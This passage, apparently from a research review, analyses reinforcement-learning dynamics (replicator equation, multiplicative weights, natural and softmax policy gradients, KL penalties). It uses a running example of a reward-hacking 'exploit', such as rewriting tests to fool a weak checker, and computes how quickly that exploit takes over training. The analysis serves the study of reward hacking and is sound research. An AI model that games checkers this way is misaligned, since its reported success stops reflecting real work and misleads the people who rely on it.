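Cross's rule allows for reward but not punishment, while Bush and Mosteller's models allow for both. Börgers and Sarin considered a version of those models in a working paper that circulated from 1993. Under certain conditions, the small-step limit of that version is the replicator equation. When those conditions fail, the replicator process still plays an important part, but probability matching also has an effect.

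The term "probability matching" comes from experiments on choice. Rivas (2011), in *Probability Matching and Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as choosing an action as often as that action is the best one, and notes that psychologists and experimental economists have reported it repeatedly. If a lamp lights up on the left 70% of the time and on the right 30%, a person who matches these probabilities guesses left 70% of the time and is right on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of trials. Always guessing left would be right on 70%.

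Punishment can produce this pattern. Take two options that succeed with probabilities f_1 and f_2. Let a success move the policy a fraction α toward the chosen option, as before, and let a failure move it a fraction α toward the other one. The expected change in the first option's share is then

E[Δp] = α[s·p(1 − p) + (1 − p)²(1 − f_2) − p²(1 − f_1)]

The term s·p(1 − p) is the replicator equation. The remaining terms come from failures, each of which pushes the learner toward the option it did not choose. They cancel the replicator term when

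p = (1 − f_2) / ((1 − f_1) + (1 − f_2))

For the lamp, f_1 = 0.7 and f_2 = 0.3, so the expected change in p is zero at p = 0.7, which is exact matching. The better option never takes over completely because it still fails sometimes, and a learner that chooses it nearly all the time receives nearly all of its punishments from it.

Suppose the checker in the running example catches one exploit in five, so that exploits earn 0.8 on average and honest attempts 0.5. Under the replicator equation, the exploit still takes over. With punishment, its average share levels off at 0.5/0.7, or 71%. If the exploit never fails, its average share does approach 100% with punishment, but it rises fastest at the beginning instead of starting slowly. Half of the honest attempts fail, and with α = 0.2 each failure moves the policy a fifth of the way toward the exploit, even if the learner has hardly ever tried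 it. At this learning rate, the average share passes one half after seven updates instead of 46.

Negative feedback by itself doesn't cause the deviation. If the learner subtracts a constant b from every reward and applies Cross's formula unchanged, b lowers f_i and f̄ equally and drops out of the expected change. A chosen option with a negative net reward loses share to the others in proportion to their existing shares, which preserves the replicator equation. But the formula can now produce negative probabilities. If an option with a 1% share is chosen and earns a net reward of −0.5, a step size of 0.2 lowers its share by 9.9 percentage points, to about −9%. Bush and Mosteller's form of punishment instead removes a fraction of the option's current share, which avoids negative shares but alters the expected change.

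*Naive Reinforcement Learning with Endogenous Aspirations* (Börgers and Sarin, 2000) presents a later model in which payoffs above the learner's aspiration level reinforce a choice and payoffs below it deter that choice. The aspiration level gradually moves toward the payoffs the learner has been getting. This can help in the long run, since a learner with a fixed and very high aspiration would be dissatisfied with even the best option. Even so, probability matching keeps the learner from settling on the option with the highest expected payoff.

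### Populations of learners

An individual Cross learner's probabilities follow the replicator equation, which also describes the shares of behaviors in a population. Lahkar and Seymour (2013) show in *Reinforcement learning in population games* that the average probabilities in a large group of such learners generally do not follow this equation. Each member has its own policy, so the state of the group is a distribution of policies, which evolves according to what they call the replicator continuity equation. The ordinary replicator equation is the special case in which all members start with the same policy.

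With two behaviors and a fixed gap the reason is short. Each learner's share grows at the rate s·p(1 − p). If m is the average share in the group and v the variance of the shares among its members, the average of p(1 − p) is m(1 − m) − v, so

dm/dt = s[m(1 − m) − v]

Differences among the learners slow the group's learning. In the extreme case, one learner in a hundred always uses the exploit and the others never do. The average share m is then 1%, the variance across learners is m(1 − m), and nothing changes because no learner uses both behaviors.

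In a milder case, half the learners start at 0.1% and half at 1.9%, so the average is again 1%. At the earlier rate of 0.1 per step, each half follows a logistic curve, with midpoints near steps 69 and 39 respectively. The group's average reaches 50% at about step 54, eight steps later than if everyone had started at 1%, and the combined curve is flatter than either half's.

In games, where rewards depend on what others do, the initial spread of policies can change the outcome as well as the timing. Lahkar and Seymour found that in coordination games with three strategies, the variance of the starting policies affects which equilibrium the group reaches. They also give a two-strategy game in which the average policy settles at a mixture while individual learners keep different policies.

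The formula for dm/dt also applies to repeated runs of a single learner. Runs that start from the same policy drift apart through sampling noise, so v becomes positive and the average of their shares falls behind the replicator path. This happens even though the expected change in each run, given its current shares, follows the replicator equation exactly.

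## Multiplicative weights and the natural policy gradient

Cross's learning rule follows the replicator equation on average, but a single run stays close to it only when the steps are small. Multiplicative weights follows the equation exactly at any step size if the learner knows the expected reward of every option and those rewards stay fixed. For a policy with a separate logit for each option, the natural policy gradient is the same rule as multiplicative weights.

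### The multiplicative-weights update

With a learning rate of η, one step of the update is

p_i → p_i·exp(ηf_i) / Σ_j p_j·exp(ηf_j)

The rule has several names, including Hedge, exponential weights and entropic mirror descent (Hennes et al.). It needs a reward for every option, including those the learner hasn't tried, whereas a Cross learner sees only the reward of the option it chose.

The denominator is the same for every behavior, so it cancels in the ratio of two shares. With two behaviors, each step multiplies the odds of the first by exp(ηf_1)/exp(ηf_2) = exp(ηs). The log-odds therefore rise by exactly ηs per step, and the shares lie on a logistic curve for any η.

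With the running example's gap of 0.5 and a large learning rate of η = 1, each step multiplies the exploit's odds by exp(0.5), or about 1.65. The last column of the table shows the result of instead adding ηp_i(f_i − f̄) to each share, which applies the replicator equation in discrete steps of size η.

| Step | Odds of the exploit | Share, multiplicative weights | Share, replicator equation in jumps |
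|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0101 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.0167 | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 0.0275 | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 0.0453 | 4.3% | 3.3% |
| 4 | 0.0746 | 6.9% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 0.123 | 11.0% | 7.3% |
| 6 | 0.203 | 16.9% | 10.6% |
| 7 | 0.334 | 25.1% | 15.4% |
| 8 | 0.551 | 35.5% | 21.9% |
| 9 | 0.909 | 47.6% | 30.5% |
| 10 | 1.499 | 60.0% | 41.1% |

Fifty steps with η = 0.2, or a single step with η = 10, would also take the exploit from 1% to exactly 60%. The jumps increase the share more slowly because they leave out the compounding within each step. At larger learning rates they can also make a share negative, as Hennes and colleagues point out, while multiplying by an exponential keeps every share positive.

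*No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (2022) derives multiplicative weights from the exact solution of the replicator equation by advancing each option's accumulated reward one step at a time. If the rewards are fixed, the discrete steps lie exactly on the continuous path.

If the rewards depend on the shares, each step uses rewards that are out of date by the end of it. For instance, with the gap s = 0.5 − p, the exploit's share converges to 50% under the replicator equation. Multiplicative weights also converges to 50% for η below 8, but with η = 10 it overshoots, and the share ends up alternating between about 14% and 86%.

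### The best step under a penalty

The same update solves an optimization problem. Suppose the learner looks for new shares q that earn a high expected reward but pays a penalty for moving away from its current shares p. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q‖p) = Σ_i q_i ln(q_i/p_i)

which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The learner chooses q to maximize

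Σ_i q_i f_i − (1/η)·KL(q‖p)

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one option to another gains nothing, so f_i − (1/η)·ln(q_i/p_i) must have the same value for every option. Then ln(q_i/p_i) equals ηf_i plus a constant, and taking exponentials gives multiplicative weights. Rad and colleagues also use this derivation. It is an example of mirror ascent, which is repeated maximization with a penalty on the distance from the current point.

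When η = 1 and the exploit's share is 1%, the best new share is 1.64%. Moving there raises expected reward by 0.0032 and incurs a penalty of 0.0017. Moving to 3% would raise expected reward by 0.0100 but incur a penalty of 0.0132.

When η is small, exp(ηf_i) is close to 1 + ηf_i, and the update becomes p_i(1 + ηf_i)/(1 + ηf̄). *Evolutionary stability implies asymptotic stability under multiplicative weights* (2016) uses this approximation to derive the replicator equation for discrete generations, which is Taylor and Jonker's version with rewards scaled by η. The change in each share is ηp_i(f_i − f̄) plus terms of order η². Dividing by η and taking η to zero gives the continuous replicator equation.

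The KL penalty produces the S-shape. If the penalty were the squared difference between the shares, Σ(q_i − p_i)²/(2η), the exploit's share would grow by ηs/2 at every step, whatever its current size. With η = 0.2, it would rise in a straight line from 1% to 50% in about ten steps. A behavior with a share of zero could also start to grow, which the replicator equation rules out.

### Distance between distributions

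For small changes δ_i in the shares, the KL divergence is approximately half of

Σ_i δ_i²/p_i

This sum is the squared length of the change under the Fisher information metric, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Harper (2009) explains in *Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory* that this is also the metric Shahshahani introduced into mathematical biology. With two behaviors, the sum equals δ²/(p(1 − p)), so changing a share by a tenth of a percentage point gives a sum about 25 times as large at 1% as at 50%.

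The direction of steepest ascent depends on how one measures length, because "steepest" means the largest gain for a given length of step. *On the Fisher Metric of Conditional Probability Polytopes* (2014) works out the gradient under the Fisher metric. For a function F of the shares, it is

p_i(∂F/∂p_i − Σ_j p_j·∂F/∂p_j)

If F is expected reward and each f_i is fixed, then ∂F/∂p_i = f_i, and following the gradient gives the replicator equation. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* notes that information geometers, who study such metrics, call this equation the natural gradient.

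Biologists know a version of this result as Kimura's maximal principle. Harper derives it from the fact that selection follows a gradient in the Shahshahani metric. The result holds only if the rewards are the slopes of some function. The rewards in rock-paper-scissors don't meet this condition, so the replicator equation still describes the motion, but the motion doesn't follow the gradient of any function.

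### Natural gradients for softmax logits

A softmax policy is trained through its logits, but the natural policy gradient measures a step in the logits by how much it changes the probabilities. It multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. Hennes and colleagues show that when each action has its own logit, this matrix is Diag(p) − pp^T. This is also the softmax Jacobian, which converts small changes in the logits into changes in the probabilities.

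With a single parameter z, the Fisher information matrix is the number p(1 − p). The ordinary gradient is s·p(1 − p), so dividing it by p(1 − p) gives a natural gradient of s. For the exploit, the natural gradient is 0.00495/0.0099 = 0.5 at a share of 1% and 0.125/0.25 = 0.5 at a share of 50%. The log-odds therefore rise at a constant rate, and the exploit's share follows a logistic curve.

With more options, the ordinary gradient is the softmax Jacobian times the list of rewards. The inverse undoes that multiplication and leaves the rewards themselves, up to a constant added to every logit. (Strictly, the matrix has no inverse, because adding a constant to all the logits changes nothing. The algorithm uses a substitute called the pseudoinverse.) Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, write the result with the advantage. For a single choice,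 it is

θ_i → θ_i + η(f_i − f̄)

Adding η(f_i − f̄) to an option's logit multiplies its probability by exp(η(f_i − f̄)) before rescaling. The factor exp(−ηf̄) is the same for every option, so it cancels in the rescaling and leaves the multiplicative weights update. At the start of the running example, the exploit's logit rises by 0.495η and the honest attempt's falls by 0.005η, so the log-odds of the exploit rise by 0.5η.

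Agarwal and colleagues prove this for sequential decisions, with a separate set of logits for each situation. The ordinary gradient scales each set's update by how often the policy reaches that situation. The natural gradient cancels this factor too, so a learner with exact advantages updates its choices in rare situations as fast as in common ones.

They also bound how long learning takes. For a single choice among K options that start out equally likely, with rewards between 0 and 1, the policy's expected reward after T steps falls short of the best option's by at most

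(ln K)/(ηT) + 1/T

The bound depends on the number of options K only through its logarithm, just as the midpoint of the logistic curve depends on the logarithm of the starting share. A learning rate η of at least ln K removes even that dependence. With a million options, this requires a learning rate of about 13.8, which is harmless when the rewards are exact but could be disastrous when they come from a few sampled answers. The bound also holds when two options are almost equally good. When the best option is clearly better than the others, the shortfall eventually shrinks exponentially, much faster than 1/T.

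In a neural network the logits share weights, and the Fisher matrix has a row and a column for every weight, so inverting it takes a great deal of computation when the network is large. Agarwal and colleagues describe an equivalent calculation that uses least squares to find the change in the weights that best fits the advantages. If no change fits them exactly, the logits do not rise by their advantages, and the takeover is no longer guaranteed to follow a logistic curve.

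### Two KL penalties

Training programs use KL penalties in two ways, which affect a takeover very differently. Rad and colleagues call both "KL regularization."

One kind of penalty is on distance from the current policy, as in the derivation of multiplicative weights. It limits the size of each step but not how far the policy can move over many steps, because each step's distance is measured from the policy that the previous step produced. An exploit with a fixed reward gap still takes over along a logistic curve.

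This result assumes that the learner fully solves the penalized problem at each step. If z is the current log-odds and z′ the new log-odds, with p′ the new share, the slope of the penalized objective is

p′(1 − p′)·[s − (z′ − z)/η]

At the starting point, z′ equals z and the penalty contributes nothing to the gradient. So a program that resets the comparison to the new policy after every ordinary gradient step follows the ordinary softmax gradient, as if there were no penalty. To reach the multiplicative-weights solution z′ = z + ηs, it has to take many gradient steps before each reset, and those steps make slow progress when the behavior is rare.

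The other kind penalizes distance from a fixed reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. With a penalty weight β, the natural gradient gives

dz/dt = s − β(z − z_ref)

where z_ref is the log-odds under the reference model. The second term pulls the policy back toward the reference, and the pull grows as the policy moves away. If training starts at the reference, the log-odds approach z_ref + s/β and stop there. For the running example with a learning rate of 0.2:

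| Penalty weight β | Final share of the exploit | Step at which it reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 46 |
| 0.05 | 99.6% | about 61 |
| 0.1 | 60% | about 125 |
| 0.2 | 11% | never |
| 0.5 | 2.7% | never |

The exploit's share passes one half only if β is less than s/ln 99, or about 0.11. A weaker penalty only delays the takeover. A stronger one keeps the exploit in the minority permanently, but it also limits the spread of any useful behavior with the same starting share and reward gap.

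Rad and colleagues include the same pull in their model of GRPO and prove that any positive penalty weight produces a single stable resting point between 0 and 100%. In their experiments with corrupted checkers they set the weight to zero to isolate the effect of the reward.

Periodically replacing the reference policy turns one kind of penalty into the other. If each round trains until the policy converges, and that policy becomes the next reference, then each round multiplies the exploit's odds by exp(s/β), which is multiplicative weights with η = 1/β. With β = 0.1, the first round raises the exploit's probability from 1% to 60%, and the second raises it to 99.6%.

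### Neural Replicator Dynamics

Hennes and colleagues designed Neural Replicator Dynamics, or NeuRD, to bring the replicator equation to neural networks without inverting a Fisher matrix. If A_i is the advantage of option i, the ordinary policy gradient changes the network's weights in the direction

Σ_i A_i·∇p_i

while NeuRD uses

Σ_i A_i·∇θ_i

The update uses the gradient with respect to each probability as the gradient with respect to the corresponding logit, so it skips the derivative of the softmax. This one-line change in a training program removes the extra factor of the probability that slows learning with the ordinary gradient.

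When each option has its own logit, ∇θ_i selects only option i's logit, so the update adds the option's advantage to that logit. This makes NeuRD identical to multiplicative weights. When a network produces the logits, NeuRD sets each logit's target to its current value plus η times the advantage, then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared distance from the targets. Hennes and colleagues prove that this amounts to using a natural gradient through the softmax and an ordinary gradient through the rest of the network.

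Because the logits keep accumulating advantages, they can grow without limit. Hennes and colleagues avoid numerical problems by blocking updates that would take a logit outside a fixed range. With two options and a range from −2 to 2, the log-odds cannot exceed 4, so the better option's share cannot rise above about 98%.

NeuRD was intended mainly for games and other settings where rewards change, but it was also tested on 16 single-player tasks in a simulated 3D environment, where it replaced the update rule of an existing agent called IMPALA. The results were mixed. On a task that required choosing the object that did not match one seen earlier, NeuRD scored 48.9 and IMPALA 7.3. On a laser-tag task with three opponents, NeuRD scored 0 and IMPALA 19.1. The NeuRD scores come from the best three of 20 runs.

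*Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics with Capped Implicit Exploration* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) identifies a drawback of leaving the softmax out of the gradient, as NeuRD does. When the learner sees only the reward of the answer it sampled, an unbiased estimate of each answer's value requires dividing that reward by the sampled answer's probability. The ordinary softmax gradient also multiplies by this probability, which cancels the division. NeuRD has no such factor, so rare answers produce very large updates when they are sampled.

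The running example shows how large they are, with the average reward of 0.505 subtracted as before:

| Sampled answer | Frequency | Push on z, ordinary gradient | Push on z, NeuRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 1% | +0.490 | +49.5 |
| Honest attempt, passes | 49.5% | −0.00495 | −0.50 |
| Honest attempt, fails | 49.5% | +0.00505 | +0.51 |
| Average | | +0.00495 | +0.50 |

NeuRD's average push equals the replicator equation's rate, but with a learning rate of 0.2, sampling the exploit once raises its share from 1% to 99.5%. For a single answer, the standard deviation of the push is about ten times its average of 0.5. Averaging over 256 answers reduces the standard deviation to about 0.3. If the exploit started at 0.1%, the standard deviation for the same batch size would be about 1, or twice the average.

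Every push in the NeuRD column is the ordinary push divided by p(1 − p), so the noise is equally large relative to the average push under both rules. While a behavior is rare and information about it is poor, the ordinary gradient takes small steps, but NeuRD takes full-size steps on the same information.

Morrill and colleagues propose a compromise that adds a constant to the probability, caps the sum at 1, and divides by the result. A constant of 0 gives NeuRD, and a constant of 1 gives nearly the ordinary gradient. With a constant of 0.1, the push from a sampled exploit falls from 49.5 to 4.5, but the average push also falls, from 0.5 to 0.05. The constant therefore reduces variance but brings back much of the slowness for rare behaviors.

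They tested the compromise on two simple control tasks, with 20 runs of 300,000 steps for each setting. In a game where the player catches a falling ball, the method was clearly less reliable with a constant of zero and nearly matched the ordinary gradient with a constant of 1. In a task that involves balancing a pole on a cart, it did substantially worse than the ordinary gradient, and the constant made little difference. Both methods used a learning rate tuned for the ordinary gradient, which gave the ordinary gradient an advantage.

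## Why the ordinary softmax policy gradient follows a different curve

Unlike the natural policy gradient, the ordinary policy gradient multiplies each logit's rate of change by the probability of the corresponding behavior. With two behaviors, this factor replaces the logistic curve with a much slower one. With three or more, it can also make the best behavior less likely for a long time before that behavior takes over.

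### From logits to probabilities

Raising the logit of option i raises that option's probability and lowers all the others:

∂p_j/∂θ_i = p_j(δ_ij − p_i)

Here δ_ij is 1 if i and j are the same option and 0 otherwise. These derivatives are the entries of the softmax Jacobian, H = Diag(p) − pp^T. Multiplying each one by f_j and adding them up gives the gradient of the average reward f̄:

∂f̄/∂θ_i = Σ_j f_j·p_j(δ_ij − p_i) = p_i·f_i − p_i·f̄ = p_i(f_i − f̄)

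The result is the right-hand side of the replicator equation, but it is the speed of a logit. In matrix form, dθ/dt = Hf, where f is the list of rewards. Finding the speed of the probabilities takes another multiplication by H:

dp/dt = H·dθ/dt = H²f

Under the natural gradient, the logits move at the rate f, up to a shared constant, so dp/dt = Hf. The replicator equation therefore contains the Jacobian H once, rather than twice as under the ordinary gradient. Rad and colleagues derive the same squared Jacobian for the expected update in their model of GRPO.

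Written out for a single behavior, the equation is

dp_i/dt = p_i(g_i − ḡ), with g_i = p_i(f_i − f̄) and ḡ = Σ_j p_j g_j

This looks like a replicator equation with g_i in place of the reward. A behavior's effective payoff is its advantage multiplied by its share, so a rare behavior has a tiny effective payoff even if its advantage is large.

### The curve for two behaviors

With two behaviors and the single parameter z, the equations become

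dz/dt = s·p(1 − p)

dp/dt = s·p²(1 − p)²

Two free logits would double both rates and halve all the times below.

Dividing by p²(1 − p)² and integrating gives

−1/p + 1/(1 − p) + 2·ln(p/(1 − p)) = C + s·t

where the starting share determines the constant C. There is no simple formula for p as a function of t, but the equation gives the time at which the behavior reaches any chosen share. The left side is zero when p is one half, so the midpoint is

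t50 = [1/p0 − 1/(1 − p0) + 2·ln((1 − p0)/p0)] / s

When the behavior starts out rare, the first term is much larger than the others, so t50 is roughly 1/(s·p0). A behavior that starts ten times rarer therefore has a t50 about ten times as long.

| Starting share | Midpoint, replicator equation | Midpoint, softmax gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | 108 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 1,013 |
| 0.01% | 9.2 | 10,017 |

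These times are for a reward gap of 1. In the running example, the gap is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.2, so each unit in the table corresponds to ten steps. The exploit reaches one half at step 1,082 instead of step 46. If it starts at 0.1%, it gets there at step 10,128 instead of step 69.

The climb from 10% to 90% takes 26.6/s, about six times as long as on the logistic curve, and the slope at the midpoint is s/16 instead of s/4. In the running example, the climb takes 266 steps whatever the starting share, but an exploit that starts at 0.1% first needs 9,995 steps to reach 10%. Its takeover therefore looks almost like a jump on a graph of the whole run.

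While the behavior is rare, its share p grows at a rate close to s·p², so 1/p falls in a nearly straight line. Barzdukas and colleagues found that reciprocals simplify the equations for any number of options. The reciprocal of an option's exponentiated logit, v_i = exp(−θ_i), changes at a rate of −(f_i − f̄)/Z, where Z is the sum of the exponentiated logits, because the factor of the option's own probability cancels.

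A straight line in 1/p means that each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. The exploit takes 514 steps to go from 1% to 2% and 264 more to reach 4%. It reaches the midpoint 568 steps after passing 2%, whereas a logistic curve extrapolated from the first doubling would put the midpoint about 2,850 steps after 2%.

The curve is symmetric, so the finish is as slow as the start. Going from 50% to 99% takes another 1,082 steps. Late in training, the rival's share is about 1/(s·t). The expected reward then falls short of its maximum by about 1/t, whereas on the logistic curve this shortfall shrinks exponentially.

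### When the best behavior loses share

Suppose three behaviors earn rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0 and start with shares of 0.01, 0.70 and 0.29. The average reward is 0.57. In the table, the column p_i(f_i − f̄) gives both the rate of change of each share under the replicator equation and the rate of change of each logit under the softmax gradient.

| Behavior | Advantage | p_i(f_i − f̄) | Speed of the share, softmax gradient |
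|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +0.43 | +0.0043 | −0.0006 |
| Middle | +0.23 | +0.1610 | +0.0673 |
| Worst | −0.57 | −0.1653 | −0.0667 |

The replicator equation raises the best behavior's share immediately, at a relative rate of 43% per unit of time. The softmax gradient lowers that share at a relative rate of 6%, even though the best behavior's logit is rising. A behavior's share grows only if its logit rises faster than the probability-weighted average logit. Here the best behavior's logit rises at only 0.0043, while the average rises at 0.065, mostly because of the middle behavior.

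The best behavior's share keeps falling until the worst behavior is about half as common as the best one, at around time 1,700. By then the best behavior's share is below 0.09%, less than a tenth of its starting value. It passes 50% only after time 6,500, compared with time 21 under the replicator equation.

This cannot happen with only two behaviors. It requires a third behavior with a reward low enough to pull the average below the reward of the middle behavior. The middle behavior then has a positive advantage and, because it is common, the gradient on its logit is nearly as large as that advantage.

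Mei, Xiao and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), using three options with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. They used a learning rate of 0.4 and exact gradients, so there was no sampling noise. Starting from shares of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. When they swapped the first two shares, so that the best option started at 0.01 and the second-best at 0.05, the policy first moved toward the second-best option and needed more than 7,000 updates to leave the resulting plateau.

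*Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) calls this a gravity well. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call the mechanism self-trapping and give a condition for avoiding it. When the policy has nearly settled on the second-best of three options, the best option's logit rises faster than the second-best's only if

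p_1/p_3 ≥ (f_2 − f_3) / (2(f_1 − f_2))

For the rewards 1, 0.8 and 0, the right side is 2, so the best option must be at least twice as common as the worst. For Mei and colleagues' rewards, it is 4. The closer the two best options are in reward, the harder the condition is to meet.

Mei and Osband study a modified gradient that gives less weight to updates from rare options with negative advantages. Its extreme form drops every term with a negative advantage. They prove that this form escapes from near a suboptimal option in a time that depends on the logarithm of the initial probability ratio, as long as the best option has enough of the remaining probability. From Mei and colleagues' bad starting point, the modified method escaped far sooner than the ordinary gradient. The condition on the remaining probability matters in the example with rewards 1, 0.8 and 0, where the best behavior has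 only a thirtieth of the probability not held by the middle one. There, even the extreme form lowers the best behavior's share at first, though at about a quarter of the ordinary gradient's speed.

### Rates of convergence

Before 2020, researchers knew that the softmax policy gradient eventually finds the best option when it has exact gradients, but not how fast. Mei and colleagues proved that after t updates with a learning rate of 0.4, the expected reward falls short of the best option's by at most

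5/(c²·t)

where c is the lowest probability that the best option has had so far. If K options start out equally likely, c is 1/K and the bound is 5K²/t. They also proved that the shortfall cannot shrink faster than in proportion to 1/t. Adding a bonus for randomness makes convergence exponential, but the policy then converges to one that still chooses worse options some of the time.

The bound can greatly overstate the time needed. With two free logits and a learning rate of 0.4, the exploit goes from 1% to 50% in about 270 updates, when the shortfall is 0.25. The bound guarantees a shortfall that small only after 200,000 updates, because it contains the square of the starting share.

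Walton (2020), in *A Short Note on Soft-max and Policy Gradients in Bandits Problems*, gives a shorter argument that accounts for both slow ends of the curve. If d is the shortfall and p* is the best option's current probability, then

dd/dt ≤ −p*²·d²

Progress is slow at the start because p* is small and slow at the end because d is small. For two behaviors with a single parameter z, this is an equality, where d = s(1 − p) and d changes at the rate −s²p²(1 − p)².

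These results concern exact gradients. With sampled rewards, the learning rate also has to be small. Walton warns that too large a rate can leave the policy wandering near the best option without ever settling on it. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) proves that total losses grow only slowly with the number of choices, but requires a learning rate of at most

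Δ_min² / (120·Δ_max·ln(nK))

where Δ_min and Δ_max are the smallest and largest gaps between the best option and a worse one, n is the number of choices and K the number of options. For two options with a gap of 0.5 and 10,000 choices, this is about 0.0004. The paper itself describes the requirement as disappointing. It is a condition for the proof, so larger rates may still work.

### Splitting a behavior into variants

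Under the softmax gradient, unlike under the replicator equation, splitting an exploit into many variants slows its spread, because each variant's logit rises in proportion to its own small probability.

Let P be the total share of a class of equally rewarded variants, and let all the rivals earn s less. If y_i is each variant's share within the favored class, and z_j each variant's share within the rival class, then

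dP/dt = s·P²(1 − P)²·(Σ_i y_i² + Σ_j z_j²)

This is Rad and colleagues' equation for GRPO without the division by the standard deviation of the rewards. Each of the two sums is a collision term, the probability that two random draws from the class are the same variant. It equals 1 for a single variant and 1/n for n equally common variants.

In the running example, the exploit's midpoint depends on how many variants there are on each side:

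| Exploit variants | Honest variants | Sum of collision terms | Midpoint (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 541 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.001 | 1,081 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.001 | 1,081 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.002 | about 541,000 |

The replicator equation gives step 46 in every row. Splitting only the exploit at most doubles the wait, because the softmax gradient still lowers the logit of the single honest behavior at full speed. When both the exploit and the honest behavior are split, no logit moves quickly.

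The table assumes that the variants within each class are equally common, but in the favored class they don't stay that way. A variant that is slightly more common than the others gains on them, so Σ y_i² rises toward 1 and the takeover speeds up. Rad and colleagues find the opposite among the rivals, whose shares even out as their class shrinks because the softmax gradient lowers the logits of the most common rivals fastest.

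Predictions from the softmax gradient therefore depend on how a researcher groups outputs. Treating all test-rewriting as one behavior assumes that its many versions share a logit. If each version had its own logit, the takeover could come much later than predicted. In a neural network, similar outputs share parameters, so reinforcing one version usually makes others more likely too. The real case is somewhere between a single shared logit and fully separate ones.

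### When rewards change

A behavior that was useless early in training may become the best one later. If the policy has nearly stopped using it by then, the softmax policy gradient increases its probability only slowly. Hennes and colleagues tested this in games whose rewards changed during learning.

In the simplest test, a learner tries to match an opponent's choice of heads or tails, winning 1 for a match and losing 1 otherwise. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The learner sees the rewards of both options after each round, so there is no sampling noise. Hennes and colleagues measured regret, the difference between the learner's total reward and what it would have earned by always playing tails, the best fixed choice.

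With multiplicative weights, regret stayed nearly constant as the game got longer. With the softmax gradient, it grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, even with the learning rate tuned for each length. When the game included a third option that always forfeits the round, the softmax gradient's regret grew in direct proportion to the number of rounds.

A rough calculation for long games shows how a useless option can hurt the learner so much. Without the forfeit, the share of tails, p, falls at a rate of about 4p² during the first phase and recovers at the same rate after the switch, so recovery takes as long as the first phase, which is 40% of the rounds. The learner wins the first 40% of the rounds, loses the next 40% and wins the last 20%, so it does as well overall as if it had always played tails.

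With the forfeit option, heads has two losing rivals in the first phase. They lower the average reward further, so the logit of heads rises twice as fast and the share of tails falls at 6p². After the switch it still recovers at only about 4p². Recovery now takes one and a half times as long as the first phase, which is all of the remaining 60%. The learner ends up losing more rounds than it wins. (Tuning the learning rate can soften this result, but in Hennes and colleagues' test it didn't stop regret from growing linearly.)

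The other tests compared the softmax gradient with NeuRD. Hennes and colleagues added up how much each player could gain by switching to a best response, a sum that is zero at equilibrium. In a version of rock-paper-scissors whose payoffs changed every 1,000 updates, this sum kept falling in each phase under NeuRD but leveled off under the softmax gradient.

They also trained neural networks on two small poker games and the card game Goofspiel, reversing the sign of all rewards every 330,000 updates. Across 40 random initializations per game, NeuRD converged faster and finished closer to equilibrium in all three games. Both methods used a policy learning rate of 0.002. The softmax gradient takes smaller steps at the same rate, so these results may partly reflect that choice. The matching game is better evidence because the two methods were tuned separately there.

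### In what sense the two are equivalent

*A Common Gradient in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kaisers, Bloembergen and Tuyls, AAMAS 2012) compares gradient ascent with learning rules related to the replicator equation. In two-action games, the equations for all of these rules contain the same reward gap, s. Gradient ascent changes the first action's probability, p, at a rate proportional to s, while Cross's learning rule changes it at a rate proportional to s·p(1 − p). Kaisers and colleagues concluded that the only difference is that gradient ascent weights all actions equally, while the replicator equation weights each action by its probability.

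The gradient ascent in that comparison adjusts probabilities directly. The softmax gradient adjusts logits, so p grows at the rate s·p²(1 − p)². With a reward gap of 1 and a starting share of 1%, direct ascent on the probability reaches one half at time 0.49, the replicator equation at 4.6 and the softmax gradient at 108. All three increase expected reward, but gradient ascent can be faster or slower than the replicator equation, depending on which parameters it adjusts.

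Hennes and colleagues state a closer connection as a theorem, calling the softmax policy gradient an approximate discretization of the replicator equation. Their proof uses the replicator equation to set a target for the next policy, p_i(1 + η(f_i − f̄)). A single gradient step toward that target, with error measured by KL divergence, is exactly a policy-gradient step.

The proof is correct, but one step doesn't reach the target. With a learning rate of 0.2, the exploit's target share is 1.099%. The step moves two free logits by 0.00099 in opposite directions, which raises the share from 1% to 1.002%, about 2% of the way to the target. The next target is computed from this new policy, so later steps never make up the shortfall. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that the two rules follow the same path over time, and Hennes and colleagues found in their own tests that they don't.

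A learner can avoid the shortfall by moving the probabilities all the way to the target. Asad, Babanezhad and colleagues (2024) use this update in *Fast Convergence of Softmax Policy Mirror Ascent*. It applies the softmax policy gradient to the probabilities instead of the logits. For a choice among fixed options, they prove that the shortfall in reward shrinks exponentially. With the ordinary gradient, given the same information and a constant learning rate, it shrinks only as 1/t.

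Some recent papers describe the relationship more loosely. A table in Garrido-Merchán's survey lists the softmax policy gradient as the counterpart of multiplicative weights, which is true of the natural gradient but not the ordinary one. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) credits earlier work by Bernasconi and colleagues with formally connecting the softmax gradient to the replicator equation. The cited result is that certain equilibria are stable, which concerns where learning ends up, not how long it takes. Rad and colleagues call their equation for GRPO a replicator flow, even though it contains the Jacobian twice.

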